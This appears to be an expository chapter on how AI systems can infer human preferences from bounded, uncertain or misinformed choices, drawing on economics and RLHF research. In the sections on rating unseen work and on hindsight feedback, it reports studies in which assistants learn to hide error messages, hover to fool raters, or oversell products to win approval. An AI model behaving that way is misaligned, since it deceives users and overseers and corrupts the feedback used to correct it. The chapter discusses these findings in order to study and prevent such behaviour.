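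Deciding whether to think also takes thought, and a person who tried to do it perfectly might never get started. Russell and Wefald used approximations that take little computation, such as valuing each calculation as if the program had to act immediately afterwards. This can miss the value of calculations that only help in combination. Suppose plan A is worth 5 and plan B is worth 4, and two separate questions about B could each raise or lower its value by 0.8, with even odds. Answering either one alone cannot lift B above 4.8, so neither seems worth answering. Answering both has a one in four chance of lifting B to 5.6, which is 0.6 more than A, so together they are worth 0.15.

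If Alice takes plan A without thinking, her choice is very weak evidence of which plan she would prefer on reflection. It suggests that an hour is worth at least 1.25 to her. But a value-learning system may assume she has already finished the calculation. With β at 1, it would then lower its probability that B is worth 10 to her from 25 percent to about 0.2 percent.

Alice may be right not to think her choice through. Bernheim and colleagues call such choices "improvable" rather than mistaken, because a shortcut can be the best a person can do given the effort that thinking takes. Someone who can calculate with less effort could still choose better for her.

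### Doubts about one's own choices

Enke and Graeber (2023), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, measured how unsure people are that they have chosen what is best for them. In one experiment, 500 online participants valued lotteries that each paid between $15 and $25 with a stated probability, and otherwise nothing. For each lottery, participants entered the sure payment they considered equally good, then stated how certain they were that the lottery's value to them lay within 50 cents of that figure. Someone who answered 70 percent had a cognitive uncertainty of 30 percent. Participants reported at least some uncertainty about 83 percent of their valuations, even though they had full information about the lotteries.

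The less certain participants were, the less they responded to the odds. An extra 10 percentage points on the chance of winning a $20 lottery raised their price for it by about $1.46 on average when they had no doubts, but by only about 79 cents when their cognitive uncertainty was 50 percent.

Enke and Graeber explain this with a model in which thinking gives a person a noisy signal of her own best decision. The noisier the signal, the closer she stays to her first reaction. Suppose that, with unlimited time to think, she would value a 90 percent chance of $20 at $18 and a 10 percent chance at $2, and that her first reaction to any such lottery is $10. If she weights her thinking at 0.6 and her first reaction at 0.4, she will state $14.80 and $5.20. She is indifferent to risk and gives these answers because she finds the question hard, but an observer would conclude that she dislikes risk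 when she is likely to win and enjoys it when she is likely to lose.

To test whether difficulty was responsible, Enke and Graeber gave some participants the probabilities as arithmetic expressions, such as (7 × 6 / 2 − 11) percent instead of 10 percent. These participants were less certain, and their prices responded even less to the odds. A taste for risk does not easily explain this, since it should not depend on how a probability is written.

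### Lotteries without risk

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, went further by comparing lotteries with versions that carried no risk. Participants valued sets of 100 boxes, such as 90 containing $25 each and 10 empty ones. In the lottery version, a participant received the contents of one box chosen at random. In the riskless version, which Oprea calls a deterministic mirror, the participant received the average of all 100 boxes, which in this example is $22.50 for certain. A participant has no reason to value that mirror at anything except $22.50, whatever their attitude to risk.

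The 184 participants in the main experiment nevertheless valued mirrors much as they valued lotteries. With lotteries, they behaved as if they disliked risk when gains were likely or losses unlikely, and sought it when gains were unlikely or losses likely. This fourfold pattern is central to prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of choice under risk. The pattern was 97 percent as strong with mirrors as with lotteries. Loss aversion, the extra weight people seem to give to losses, was 80 percent as strong. Participants who showed these patterns more strongly with mirrors also tended to show them more strongly with lotteries (correlation 0.62). Oprea concluded that much of what economists had taken for attitudes to risk comes from the difficulty of working out what a lottery is worth.

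*Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment* (Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzed the data and attributed the result to a confusing design. Three quarters of the participants had got at least one comprehension question wrong, so some may have thought the mirrors paid out like lotteries. Participants also valued plainly better options below worse ones 5 to 10 times as often as those in earlier studies. Such noise can look like the fourfold pattern. For example, someone who answers at random between $0 and $25 will average $12.50, which is too little for 90 full boxes and too much for 10. The participants who made no comprehension errors mostly valued the mirrors correctly, but still valued the lotteries as prospect theory predicts.

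Another critique, *New Comment on Oprea (2024)*, reports that 55 percent of participants valued 90 boxes of $25 below 10 boxes of $25. Among participants who made no such errors, valuations of mirrors were much closer to the correct amounts.

Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answered that the comprehension questions were meant to train participants, and that their error rate fell sharply as they received corrections. He also objected to the critics' use of medians. Among participants who made no errors in training, the mean valuation of every mirror used to measure these patterns still differed from the correct amount in the direction that prospect theory predicts.

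The two statistics are compatible, because the median will be right and the mean wrong if most careful participants value a mirror correctly and the rest err mainly in one direction. In that case Oprea found a real error, but most of the careful participants did not make it, so it cannot explain how that majority valued lotteries.

Bernheim and colleagues have since run larger experiments, with more than 4,000 participants in all. In the one closest to Oprea's, participants chose between a sure amount and a bag of tickets. The sure amount was $1 more than the average ticket in half the choices and $1 less in the other half, so someone who cared only about the average would take the sure amount 50 percent of the time.

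When people saw prominent reminders of which tasks involved no risk, they took the sure amount in 53 percent of the riskless tasks and 76 percent of the risky ones. Among people who answered every comprehension question correctly, whether or not they saw the reminders, the rates were 49 and 81 percent. People who understood the tasks were averse to real risk but showed no sign of risk aversion in the riskless tasks.

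Bernheim and colleagues mainly studied aversion to small risks, so their results do not settle what causes loss aversion or the rest of the fourfold pattern. But the results make it much harder to argue that people dislike risk in lotteries only because lotteries are difficult to value. Participants given the reminders still chose the smaller payment in 27 percent of the riskless tasks, but these errors hardly favored the sure amount.

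### What doubt can tell an observer

People's doubts may not show which of their choices are errors. In another of their experiments, Bernheim and colleagues asked participants to rate their confidence in each choice involving risk from 0 to 100. People took the safer option in 43 percent of the choices they rated below 50, and in 78 percent of the others. If low confidence marks an error, taking the risk was more likely to be an error than playing it safe, which is the opposite of what the mirrors suggested.

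Bernheim and colleagues think low confidence in a choice often reflects uncertainty about the outcome rather than about preferences, and this uncertainty remains even when someone has chosen well. When they asked people why they were not fully confident in a risky choice, the top-rated reason in half the cases was that they could not know what they would get.

In their 2026 note, Enke and Graeber replied that risk can also make it hard to know which option is best. They repeated the survey with 206 people and added a question to separate the two meanings. In 74 percent of the cases where this reason came top, people said the risk had made them unsure of their best decision. They agree, however, that cognitive uncertainty is not a general detector of mistakes. A system could reasonably treat a person's doubts as a sign that she found a choice hard, but not that she chose wrongly.

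A machine that treats every pattern in Alice's choices as her attitude to risk may buy her overpriced insurance because she once struggled with a percentage. But if it treats every failure to maximize the average payoff as an error, it will take more risk with her savings than she wants. The experiments support respecting the caution people show in choices they understand, and doubting any pattern that grows when the arithmetic gets harder. The machine can check by showing her the same gamble in a simpler form. If her answer changes, at least one of the two answers does not reflect a stable attitude to risk.

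### Modeling someone who stops thinking

The Boltzmann formula accounts for errors by adding randomness. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) point out in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* that the formula makes the probability of an action depend on how good the action is, but not on how hard it is to discover that the action is good. Someone who overlooks a distant prize in a maze can therefore look the same as someone who doesn't want it.

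The alternative is to model the person as a planner with bounded search, who looks only a limited number of steps ahead. Suppose Harriet can walk to a blue star 2 steps away or an orange one 6 steps away. The system initially assigns equal probability to her preferring either color and, independently, to her seeing 3 or 10 steps ahead. She walks to the blue star. She may prefer blue, or she may prefer orange but see only 3 steps ahead and so have missed the orange star. The probability that she prefers orange therefore falls from one half to one third.

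Next time, both stars are 2 steps away, and she takes the orange one. If she makes no other errors, she must prefer orange and see only 3 steps ahead. A system using the Boltzmann formula would count one choice for each color and infer that she is indifferent.

Jacob and colleagues turn this into a general method. The system considers every combination of goals and thinking budget, where the budget is the number of steps for which the person's planning runs. It adds up the explanations for her behavior like this:

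P(actions | goals) = sum over every budget k of P(k) × P(actions | goals, k)

The system then looks for the goals and the distribution of budgets that make the observed actions most probable. Planning from scratch for every budget would be slow, but many planning methods improve an answer step by step, so a search 20 steps deep also produces the answers for all the smaller budgets.

Jacob and colleagues first tried the method on simulated agents in a maze with five exits. The agents looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead. The method predicted their next move correctly 44 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for a Boltzmann model, and recovered their budgets almost perfectly. This was a favorable test, because the agents planned in exactly the way the method assumed. Jacob and colleagues also report that the method matched or outperformed Boltzmann models on human data from chess games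 and a game of describing colors to a partner. The budgets it inferred were also related to the players' skill.

Predicting a chess move is easier than inferring what someone wants, because nearly all chess players want to win. With Alice, the system must infer both her goals and her computation budget from the same choices, and several combinations may explain them. The basic method also draws a person's budget from the same distribution whatever is at stake, whereas the value of computation implies that people should think longer when the stakes are high.

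The time a person takes to choose is further evidence of her preferences. In the drift-diffusion model, which psychologists use for quick decisions, a person accumulates noisy impressions of two options until one is far enough ahead. If the options differ greatly in value to her, she usually decides quickly. With one convenient choice of units, a difference in utility of 0.5 leads her to choose the better option 73 percent of the time, after 0.92 seconds on average. A difference of 2 raises this to 98 percent and cuts the average time to 0.48 seconds. The choice probabilities are the same as in the Boltzmann formula with β at 2, but the times also help the system tell a strong preference from a weak one that happened to lead to the same choice.

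Response times can mislead too. Harriet refused durian without hesitation because she had never questioned her opinion of it. A slow answer may mean that two options are close in value, or that the person is confused. When Bernheim and colleagues had people write down what each risky option could pay, those who got it wrong took 65 seconds on average, against 45 for those who got it right. Enke and Graeber found that the total time people spent on their study had little relation to how uncertain they felt. Response times are probably most useful for simple, repeated choices, where the system can compare each response time with the person's usual one.

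### When the machine does the working out

A machine may be able to do the work that would take Alice an hour she can't spare, and do it with very little computation, so she could gain the extra 1.25 while giving up almost nothing. But if the machine's analysis runs to thousands of pages, she will read only a summary. Her verdict is then evidence of what she thinks of the summary, and only indirect evidence of what she would think of the plan.

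Leaving details out of a summary hardly matters to the Go player, who only needs to know his chance of winning from each position, provided that the program has estimated it well. But a summary of a life plan has to leave things out, and what it omits may be decisive. Suppose that plan B's good pay is worth 7 to Alice, its friendships are worth 3, and its night shifts take away 8. Plan B is then worth 2 to her, so she would be better off with plan A, which is worth 5. If the summary omits the night shifts, plan B appears to be worth 10 and she approves it.

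She has correctly judged what she was shown. But a system that took her judgment as approval of the whole plan would infer that she did not mind night shifts. If its developers rewarded it for winning her approval, it could learn to leave night shifts out of what it shows her. The system could instead ignore her verdict because it calculates better than she does, but that raises the question of when a machine should defer to a less capable person.

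One safeguard is to ask people what they think they are choosing. In their main experiment, Bernheim and colleagues had some participants fill in a table before each choice, showing what each option would pay and with what probability. Others filled in the tables only after making all their choices. In the riskless tasks, those who filled in the tables first chose the smaller payment 11 percent of the time, against 24 percent for the others. In the risky tasks, the two groups chose a sure amount over a gamble about equally often, 74 percent of the time for those who did the tables first and 76 percent for the others. Writing down the consequences seems to have corrected errors about the options without much changing attitudes to risk.

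Asking Alice to describe plan B in her own words before she approves it might catch similar misunderstandings. But it would not reveal the night shifts, because she could restate the summary accurately without having heard of them.

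## Preferences that depend on missing information

When Alice approved plan B without having heard of its night shifts, all she lacked was a fact.

We need to separate outcomes from options to describe such cases. An outcome is the way things turn out, such as a long career in a mine that stays open. An option is something a person can choose now, such as accepting a job at the mine, and it may lead to any of several outcomes. Alice can rank all the outcomes confidently and still choose the wrong option, because she doesn't know which outcome it will bring. Learning more about the mine may reverse her ranking of the options without changing her ranking of the outcomes.

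### What a fact is worth

Suppose Alice has thought hard about both careers and settled on new figures. Being a librarian is worth 5 to her. Being a miner is worth 8 if the mine stays open and −2 if it closes, and she thinks it has a 60 percent chance of staying open. Mining then has an expected utility of

0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × (−2) = 4

so she picks the library. If the mine does stay open, she will have missed a career worth 3 more to her, though she reasoned correctly from what she knew.

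Now suppose she can find out what will happen to the mine before she chooses. If it is safe she will become a miner, and if it is closing she will become a librarian. Her expected result is

0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 5 = 6.8

which is 1.8 more than the 5 she gets by choosing now. This difference is the value of information: how much better a person can expect to do by learning a fact before choosing. The value of computation is its counterpart for thinking. She should look up the mine's prospects if that takes less than 1.8 worth of time and trouble.

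Knowing whether the mine will stay open is worth most to Alice when her decision is close. If the mine has a 70 percent chance of staying open, mining and the library are equally good for her, and knowing is worth 2.1. At 80 percent she would choose mining anyway, so knowing would help only if the mine were going to close, and it is worth 1.4. At 99 percent it is worth 0.07. Unreliable information is also worth less. At her original 60 percent, a forecast from a geologist who is right 80 percent of the time is worth 0.88, about half as much as knowing for certain.

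*On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* traces decision theorists' measures of this value back to the 1950s. Schlaifer (1959) used the expected gain in money, which suits people who are indifferent to risk. For everyone else, Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) used the increase in expected utility, as in Alice's 1.8, and Howard (1967) used the highest price the person should pay for the fact. A price is easier to compare between people, because each person's utility scale has an arbitrary unit.

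### What she knew when she chose

Suppose the mine is safe, and a value-learning system has seen the accounts that prove it. The system doesn't know whether Alice would like mining, so it gives even odds to a job in an open mine being worth 8 or 2 to her. Alice then chooses the library.

If the system assumes that Alice has seen the accounts too, her choice looks like strong evidence that she would dislike mining. With β at 1, someone who valued the job at 8 would turn it down less than 5 percent of the time, and someone who valued it at 2 would turn it down more than 95 percent of the time. The system's probability that she would like mining falls from 50 percent to 5 percent, so it stops suggesting the job that would be better for her.

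If the system knows that Alice gave the mine a 60 percent chance, the probability falls only to 42 percent, because even someone who would love mining would usually choose the library at those odds. If the mine had been closing and Alice had known it, she would have chosen the library whatever she thought of mining, so the probability would have stayed at 50 percent. What the system should conclude from her choice therefore depends on what she knew.

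The system therefore needs information about Alice's beliefs, but her choice alone does not reveal them. If closure is worth −2 to her, mining has an expected utility of 4 whether she values a job at an open mine at 8 and thinks the mine has a 60 percent chance of staying open, or values the job at 10 and thinks the chance is 50 percent. The expected utility is also 4 if she values the job at 4 and is certain the mine will stay open. She would choose the library equally often in all three cases.

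Economists who study sequences of choices, such as when to replace a car, have the same difficulty. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare economists' methods with those of computer scientists and explain that choices alone cannot identify a person's rewards, her beliefs and how much she discounts the future. Even with two situations and two actions, they count eleven unknowns in the model, while perfect data on her behavior supplies only two numbers.

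Economists usually handle this by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. This is weaker than assuming that Alice knows what will happen to the mine. It requires only that when she gives a mine a 60 percent chance of staying open, about 60 percent of such mines do. Rawat and Rust still call it a strong assumption, and it rules out the mistakes that matter here.

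Researchers can infer what someone believes from their choices if they already know what that person wants. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Anderson and colleagues of professional tennis players, who presumably want to win each game they serve. Given that goal, the directions of their serves reveal what they believe about their chances. A machine that is still learning what a person wants can't use this method, because it doesn't know the person's goals in advance.

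Another way is to observe someone under different conditions. If the owners guaranteed the mine's future, Alice would take the job 95 percent of the time if she valued it at 8 and 27 percent of the time if she valued it at 4. Showing her the accounts would serve the same purpose.

Her questions are also evidence of her preferences. If a job in an open mine were worth less than 5 to her, she would choose the library regardless, and information about the mine would have no value for her decision. So if she spends an afternoon reading about coal reserves, the system can infer that she would probably take the job if she knew the mine would stay open, unless she is reading out of interest in geology.

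### Inferring beliefs and preferences together

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, by Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, describes a system that models many possible people, each with their own utilities, beliefs, impatience and tendency to make random errors. The system uses Bayes' rule to infer all of these features together, instead of the utilities alone.

Their examples take place in a small town with a Vegetarian Cafe, a Noodle Shop and two branches of a Donut Store. In one, a man takes a longer route than necessary to the Vegetarian Cafe. The route avoids a Donut Store, so he may have been avoiding temptation. But it also passes the Noodle Shop, which is closed. He probably set out for noodles and settled for the cafe if he believed the shop was open, but his route is no evidence of whether he likes noodles if he knew it was closed. The system considers these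 explanations together, so evidence about what he believed also changes its estimate of what he wanted.

The temptation in this example comes from hyperbolic discounting, the tendency to give extra weight to immediate rewards. Someone with this tendency may take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. Some people foresee this and plan around it, while others set out for the cafe and give in when they pass the donuts.

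Evans and colleagues tested the system by comparing its conclusions with those of people who saw the same walks. In one test, 71 people wrote their own explanations, 31 for a walk that ended at the donuts and 40 for the longer route. For both walks, the system's three most plausible kinds of explanation matched the participants', with false beliefs and plain preferences ranked above temptation. In another test, 50 people saw someone choose donuts twice and the cafe once. The system assigned a 59 percent probability that this person really preferred the cafe, and 54 percent of the people agreed. A version of the system that didn't model temptation inferred a preference for donuts.

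The 54 percent figure has a margin of error of 7 points, so the true split could be even. More importantly, the tests show that the system guesses as people do, but they can't show whether either guesses correctly, because the walkers were invented and had no real preferences. The paper lists finding a better standard than human guesses as a priority.

### Learning from hard calls

Uncertainty about the world can also make preferences easier to learn. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) studies this with inverse decision theory, which uses a person's yes-or-no decisions to infer how they weigh one kind of error against another.

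Their main example is an emergency doctor deciding whether to treat patients for a heart attack. She can err by treating someone who isn't having one or by not treating someone who is. Only the ratio between the losses from these errors affects her decisions, so we can call the loss from needless treatment c and the loss from a missed heart attack 1 − c. If a patient has a probability q of having a heart attack, treating has an expected loss of (1 − q) × c, and not treating has an expected loss of q × (1 − c). Treating is therefore at least as good as not treating whenever q is at least c.

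A doctor who thinks a missed heart attack is nine times as bad as needless treatment treats everyone whose risk is at least 10 percent. Suppose a colleague treats only patients whose risk is at least 30 percent. Both treat a patient who is almost certainly having a heart attack, and both send home one who almost certainly isn't. They differ only over patients with risks between 10 and 30 percent, so only their decisions about those patients can show which doctor has which preference. In the same way, nobody would quarantine a traveler with a perfectly reliable negative test, but people who care more about public health than about freedom of movement may quarantine one who has symptoms and no test result.

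An observer can estimate c by finding the risk at which the doctor starts to treat. To place it within a margin ε, the observer needs to see at least one patient within ε on each side. Laidlaw and Russell prove that this happens with probability at least 1 − δ after

m = log(2/δ) / (p × ε)

decisions, where log is the natural logarithm and p measures how common patients near the threshold are. If patients' risks are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, p is 1, and 74 decisions are enough to find c within 0.05 with 95 percent confidence. If patients near the threshold are a tenth as common, it takes about 740. If every case is obvious, p is zero and no amount of data will do. Laidlaw and Russell also prove that no other method can need fewer decisions by more than a constant factor.

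Alice's career choice has the same form. Becoming a miner when the mine is about to close would lose her 7, and becoming a librarian when the mine is safe would lose her 3. She should therefore take the mining job when the chance that the mine stays open is at least 7 in 10. An observer who saw her refuse at 68 percent and accept at 72 would learn this ratio of her losses, though not the utilities themselves. Her refusal at 60 percent shows only that her threshold is higher than that.

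This does not contradict the finding that beliefs and preferences are hard to separate, because the theory assumes that the observer knows the same odds as the doctor. If the doctor has c = 0.1 but believes every patient's risk is twice what it is, she will start treating at a true risk of 5 percent. An observer who doesn't know that she overestimates the risk will wrongly conclude that she considers a missed heart attack 19 times as bad as needless treatment.

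Laidlaw and Russell do allow for some errors. A hurried doctor might look only at blood pressure and heart rate. If the observer knows this, they can work out the odds from those two readings and find her threshold with about as many decisions as before. If the observer doesn't know which readings she uses, the theory needs a further technical condition and more data. Guaranteeing twice the precision then takes four times as many decisions. Knowing only that her decisions are close to the best possible is not enough to find her threshold, even with unlimited data. The theory also assumes that she minimizes expected losses, which the experiments on lotteries suggest many people do not.

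### Rating work that people cannot fully see

People who rate an AI system's output often have less information about it than the system does. An assistant may search the web, edit files and run programs, while the rater sees only its final message. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a rater who forms a belief about what happened from what she can see, and prefers whichever result she expects to be better. Standard RLHF assumes that she saw everything, so it trains the assistant to do what looks best to her.

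In one example, an assistant installs software, and a rater reads a log of its work. One installation may fail, but the assistant can hide the error message. If the log doesn't mention that installation, the rater can't tell whether the assistant skipped it or tried, failed and hid the error. Suppose that skipping is worth 0 to her, a failure she can see is worth −5, and a hidden one is worth −6. If she gives a hidden failure a probability of 10 percent, she will value a log that omits the installation at −0.6. She will prefer it to a log that shows the failure, which is worth −5, and the assistant will learn to hide its errors. She would prefer the log that shows the failure only if she gave a hidden one a probability above five-sixths.

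Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. Too much suspicion causes the opposite problem, which they call overjustification. In their second example, a successful installation leaves no message by default. A suspicious rater assumes that silence means the assistant did nothing, so the assistant learns to print long logs that she would rather not read. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done, leaving no time to plan next week's.

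They prove that raters cannot escape both problems just by choosing the right level of suspicion, unless the behavior that looks best to them is also the best. When it isn't, an assistant that learns to look best must inflate its results, overjustify them or both. (The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same log.)

A system could do better by accounting for what the rater believes. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated cases based on the two examples. Standard RLHF found the best behavior in none of them, while the version that knew the rater's beliefs found it in three. In the fourth, the feedback didn't contain enough information. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors, so comparing logs can't show how the rater would value each kind of success separately. The same gap existed in one of the three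 successes, which the researchers attributed to luck. They also specified the simulated rater's beliefs exactly, which nobody can do for a real rater.

### Modeling what raters believe

In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) try to make human evaluators' beliefs about what an AI is doing easier to specify. One of their examples comes from an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. The hand sometimes only hovered between the ball and the camera, and raters who thought it was holding the ball approved. A system with an accurate model of the raters' beliefs could attribute their approval to grasping instead of hovering.

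People are unlikely to hold a probability for every possible sequence of events, so Lang and Forré describe a belief as a list of features and how strongly the rater thinks each is present. Her rating is the sum of those strengths, each multiplied by how much she values the feature. In another example, a child gives a rating of 1 to a story with a jumbled timeline and a moral. She gives 4 to a story whose timeline is three times as jumbled and whose moral is twice as strong. Both ratings fit only if she values jumbled timelines at 2 and morals at −1. If she also gives −3 to a story with rule-breaking and a moral, she must value rule-breaking at −2.

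The same equations work with the strengths the rater believes are present instead of the true ones, provided that her beliefs are known. Her values can be worked out from her ratings if her beliefs vary enough. If she has never heard a frightening story, her ratings cannot show whether she likes being frightened, and if she believes that two features always occur together, they cannot show which one she values. Lang and Forré suggest using large AI models to supply the features, but their paper is theoretical and doesn't test the idea.

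*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that available datasets typically record a prompt, two responses and which one the rater preferred, but seldom the rater's state of mind or what she had seen before. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) treats a user's beliefs and interpretations as hidden facts that the system must estimate from the whole conversation, since a method that uses only the latest message cannot distinguish two users who type the same words but understand the situation differently. The paper derives limits on how far errors in these estimates can distort the learned reward, but its method cannot recover beliefs that leave no trace in the conversation.

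A user may also lack information because getting it would take too much work. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, consider an assistant that proposes changes to something like a computer program. The user may reject a change because it is bad or because it is too large to check. In their model, she accepts with probability

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−κ × (gain − ρ × burden)))

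where gain is how much the change would improve things for her, burden is how hard it is to check, ρ is how much that difficulty puts her off, and κ plays the role of β. In their illustration κ is 1, ρ is 0.5, the gain equals the size of the change, and the burden is the square of its size. She accepts a change of size 1 about 62 percent of the time and one of size 3 about 18 percent of the time, although the larger change is three times as good.

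An assistant that ignored the burden would infer that she disliked large improvements. Zhu and colleagues also show that her answers reveal most about ρ when the proposed change is one she will probably reject, which in this illustration means a change of about size 3. An assistant that proposes only what she is likely to accept will therefore be slow to learn why she refuses. Their planner takes this into account and did better than simpler ones in simulations where checking was the main obstacle, but they have not yet tested it with people.

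### Feedback after the consequences

Developers can give raters the missing facts before they rate, instead of modeling what the raters believe. *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation; Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) does this by collecting ratings after raters have seen the consequences of an assistant's advice. Few developers can wait for real consequences, so a language model simulates them.

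The main example is a shopping assistant. A customer might need a television with 8K resolution and have to rely on the assistant to learn which of three models have it. If she rates the conversation immediately, her rating depends on how well she expects the purchase to turn out, so the assistant can raise it by overselling. With hindsight feedback, she learns whether the television she bought meets her requirement before she rates the conversation.

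Liang and colleagues trained two small language models both on immediate ratings and with hindsight, using a larger model to play the customer and supply the ratings. A purchase that failed the customer's requirement scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. Any other purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when a $400 product would have done scored 0.8. As training on immediate ratings went on, the simulated customers grew more satisfied while their purchases got worse. In one example, the assistant trained on immediate ratings said that two of three televisions had 8K resolution, while the version trained with hindsight correctly said that none did.

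They then had 200 people shop with one assistant or the other:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score of the purchase decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regretted decisions, judged by returns | 64% | 23% |

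The two assistants' immediate ratings barely differ, so a developer who collected only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest assistant. On average, people who used the other assistant would have been better off buying nothing.

For this to work, the simulated consequences must be independent of what the assistant told the customer, but they don't have to be perfectly accurate. If the simulator wrongly shows a television as having 8K resolution, it will mislead the rater, but the assistant cannot earn a better rating by making the same claim more persuasively. Lang and colleagues' installation assistant would likewise lose its incentive to hide errors if the simulation revealed whether the software worked.

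Hindsight can also mislead, because good decisions can turn out badly. If the mine had an 80 percent chance of staying open, advising Alice to take the job would be right, but one time in five she would later think the advice was terrible. A system that learned from a single outcome could draw the wrong lesson. Simulation helps because it can produce many outcomes for the same decision. Averaged over those outcomes, mining would be worth 6 to her and the library 5. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that decisions whose consequences unfold over many stages will need more elaborate simulations than a single purchase does.

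The researchers also told the shoppers what to look for, so the shoppers lacked only facts about the products. The study therefore tests the effect of hindsight on informational uncertainty alone. A simulator could show Alice that the mine will close in three years, but it could show her how she would feel about the coal dust only if it already had information about her tastes.

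## Finding out a preference, forming one, and having one changed

Suppose Harriet turns down durian on Monday and asks for it on Friday. She may have tasted some on Wednesday and found out that she likes it. She may have had no view on Monday and refused only because of how the waiter asked. Or she may have preferred other fruit on Monday and come to prefer durian by Friday. A value-learning system with only these two choices as data could not distinguish between the three explanations.

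The three cases differ in whether Harriet was wrong on Monday. If she discovered a preference, she was wrong, because she would have liked durian then as much as she does now. If her preference changed, she was right on Monday but had a different preference by Friday. If she constructed her preference, she had no ranking on Monday to be right or wrong about, and the circumstances of the choice helped to produce one.

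The system should treat Monday's refusal differently in each case. If she discovered her preference, the refusal was a mistaken guess. If her preference changed, the refusal is good evidence of what she wanted then but poor evidence of what she wants now. If she constructed her answer, it is partly evidence about the waiter.

### Update and change

Russell makes a similar distinction on pages 241 and 242 of *Human Compatible*. In preference update, Harriet is unsure of her preferences and learns more about them from experience. In preference change, she comes to have a different preference without getting any evidence about the old one, as might happen after brain surgery. Russell adds that an update can make a weak, provisional preference more definite. That sounds more like forming a preference than finding one out, so construction doesn't clearly fit either of his two categories.

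Durian is the simplest case of update, provided that an earlier bite would have given Harriet the same result.

An acquired taste is harder to classify. Suppose someone finds her first ten cups of coffee unpleasant and enjoys every later one. She really did dislike coffee at first, so she has not just learned something about herself. But she has always preferred drinks she enjoys to drinks she doesn't. Whether her preference changed depends on whether we describe the outcome as "drinking coffee" or "drinking something enjoyable".

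Russell's definition of a preference as a ranking of whole future lives makes it too easy to claim that someone had a preference all along. Under this definition, we could also say that she always preferred a life with a coffee habit and needed ten cups to find out. But by the same reasoning, anyone who would crave heroin after ten doses has always preferred a life of addiction.

A persuasive advertisement can work in several ways at once. If it truthfully tells Harriet that a phone's battery lasts two days, it removes informational uncertainty without changing her ranking of outcomes. If the claim is false, she is mistaken about the phone. If the advertisement only shows the phone in the hands of people she envies, it may create a new wish. One check is to explain to her how the advertisement works and see whether she still wants the phone, but this is not conclusive because a wish the advertisement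 created may survive the explanation.

Drug addiction is the clearest case of having a preference changed. Before the first dose, a person may know what addiction does and correctly believe that she prefers a life without it. The drug then alters what she wants by acting on her brain. She also learns what the drug feels like, so even this case involves some new information.

Russell sees two problems with preference change that do not arise with update. The first is whether the preferences that count are the ones a person has when she decides or the ones she will have afterwards. Someone deciding whether to become a parent faces this problem, and so do doctors whose patients change their minds about end-of-life care once seriously ill. The second is why anyone would seek a change. If Harriet prefers A to B and knows that an experience will make her prefer B, having that experience will lead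 her to choose something she does not now want. The coffee drinker does have a reason to persist if she expects years of enjoyment, but that reason comes from a preference she already has.

### Do people have preferences to discover?

In *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996), the economist Charles Plott proposed the discovered preference hypothesis. In *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, Sugden (2024) describes it as the hypothesis that everyone has coherent preferences, though their decisions may not reveal them at first. Under this hypothesis, people are prone to various biases when a task is unfamiliar, but with enough experience and enough at stake, they arrive at "considered choices" that reflect stable preferences.

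One of Bernheim and colleagues' experiments fits Plott's hypothesis. Writing down what each option would pay more than halved people's errors about riskless payments but hardly changed their caution about real gambles, as if careful work had uncovered a preference that was already there. However, the experiment tested only attention, and Plott's hypothesis is also about practice. Sugden and colleagues tested practice directly and found that departures from expected utility theory often persisted after people repeated the same tasks for real money.

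The psychologist Paul Slovic argued instead that people often construct their preferences when someone asks for them. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes an effect that Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reported in 1971. People may choose option A over option B, yet give B the higher value when asked to put a number on each. If both answers came from the same ranking, the order should not depend on how the question is asked.

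In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed 55 business students six products with an average shop price of about $70. The students first said whether they would buy each product for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then stated the most they would pay. Either answer could lead to a real purchase. Students whose digits were in the top fifth would pay an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth. Yet more than 95 percent of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball.

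Ariely and colleagues suggest that people start with a range of acceptable prices instead of a single value. Suppose a student would accept any price from $5 to $30 for an ordinary wine and from $10 to $50 for a rare one, and her digits are 25. Her first answer could go either way. If she agrees to buy the ordinary wine for $25, she then has to value the rare one at more than $25 to be consistent. An observer who saw only her later answers would see orderly preferences but couldn't tell where they came from.

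Lack of experience does not explain the effect. In a second experiment, 132 people listened to a 30-second high-pitched scream through headphones and then said how much they would want to be paid to hear it again. Those first asked about a payment of 50 cents wanted 60 cents on average, while those first asked about 10 cents wanted 40. A follow-up by the same researchers, *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, suggests that people may not always even know whether a familiar activity is pleasant.

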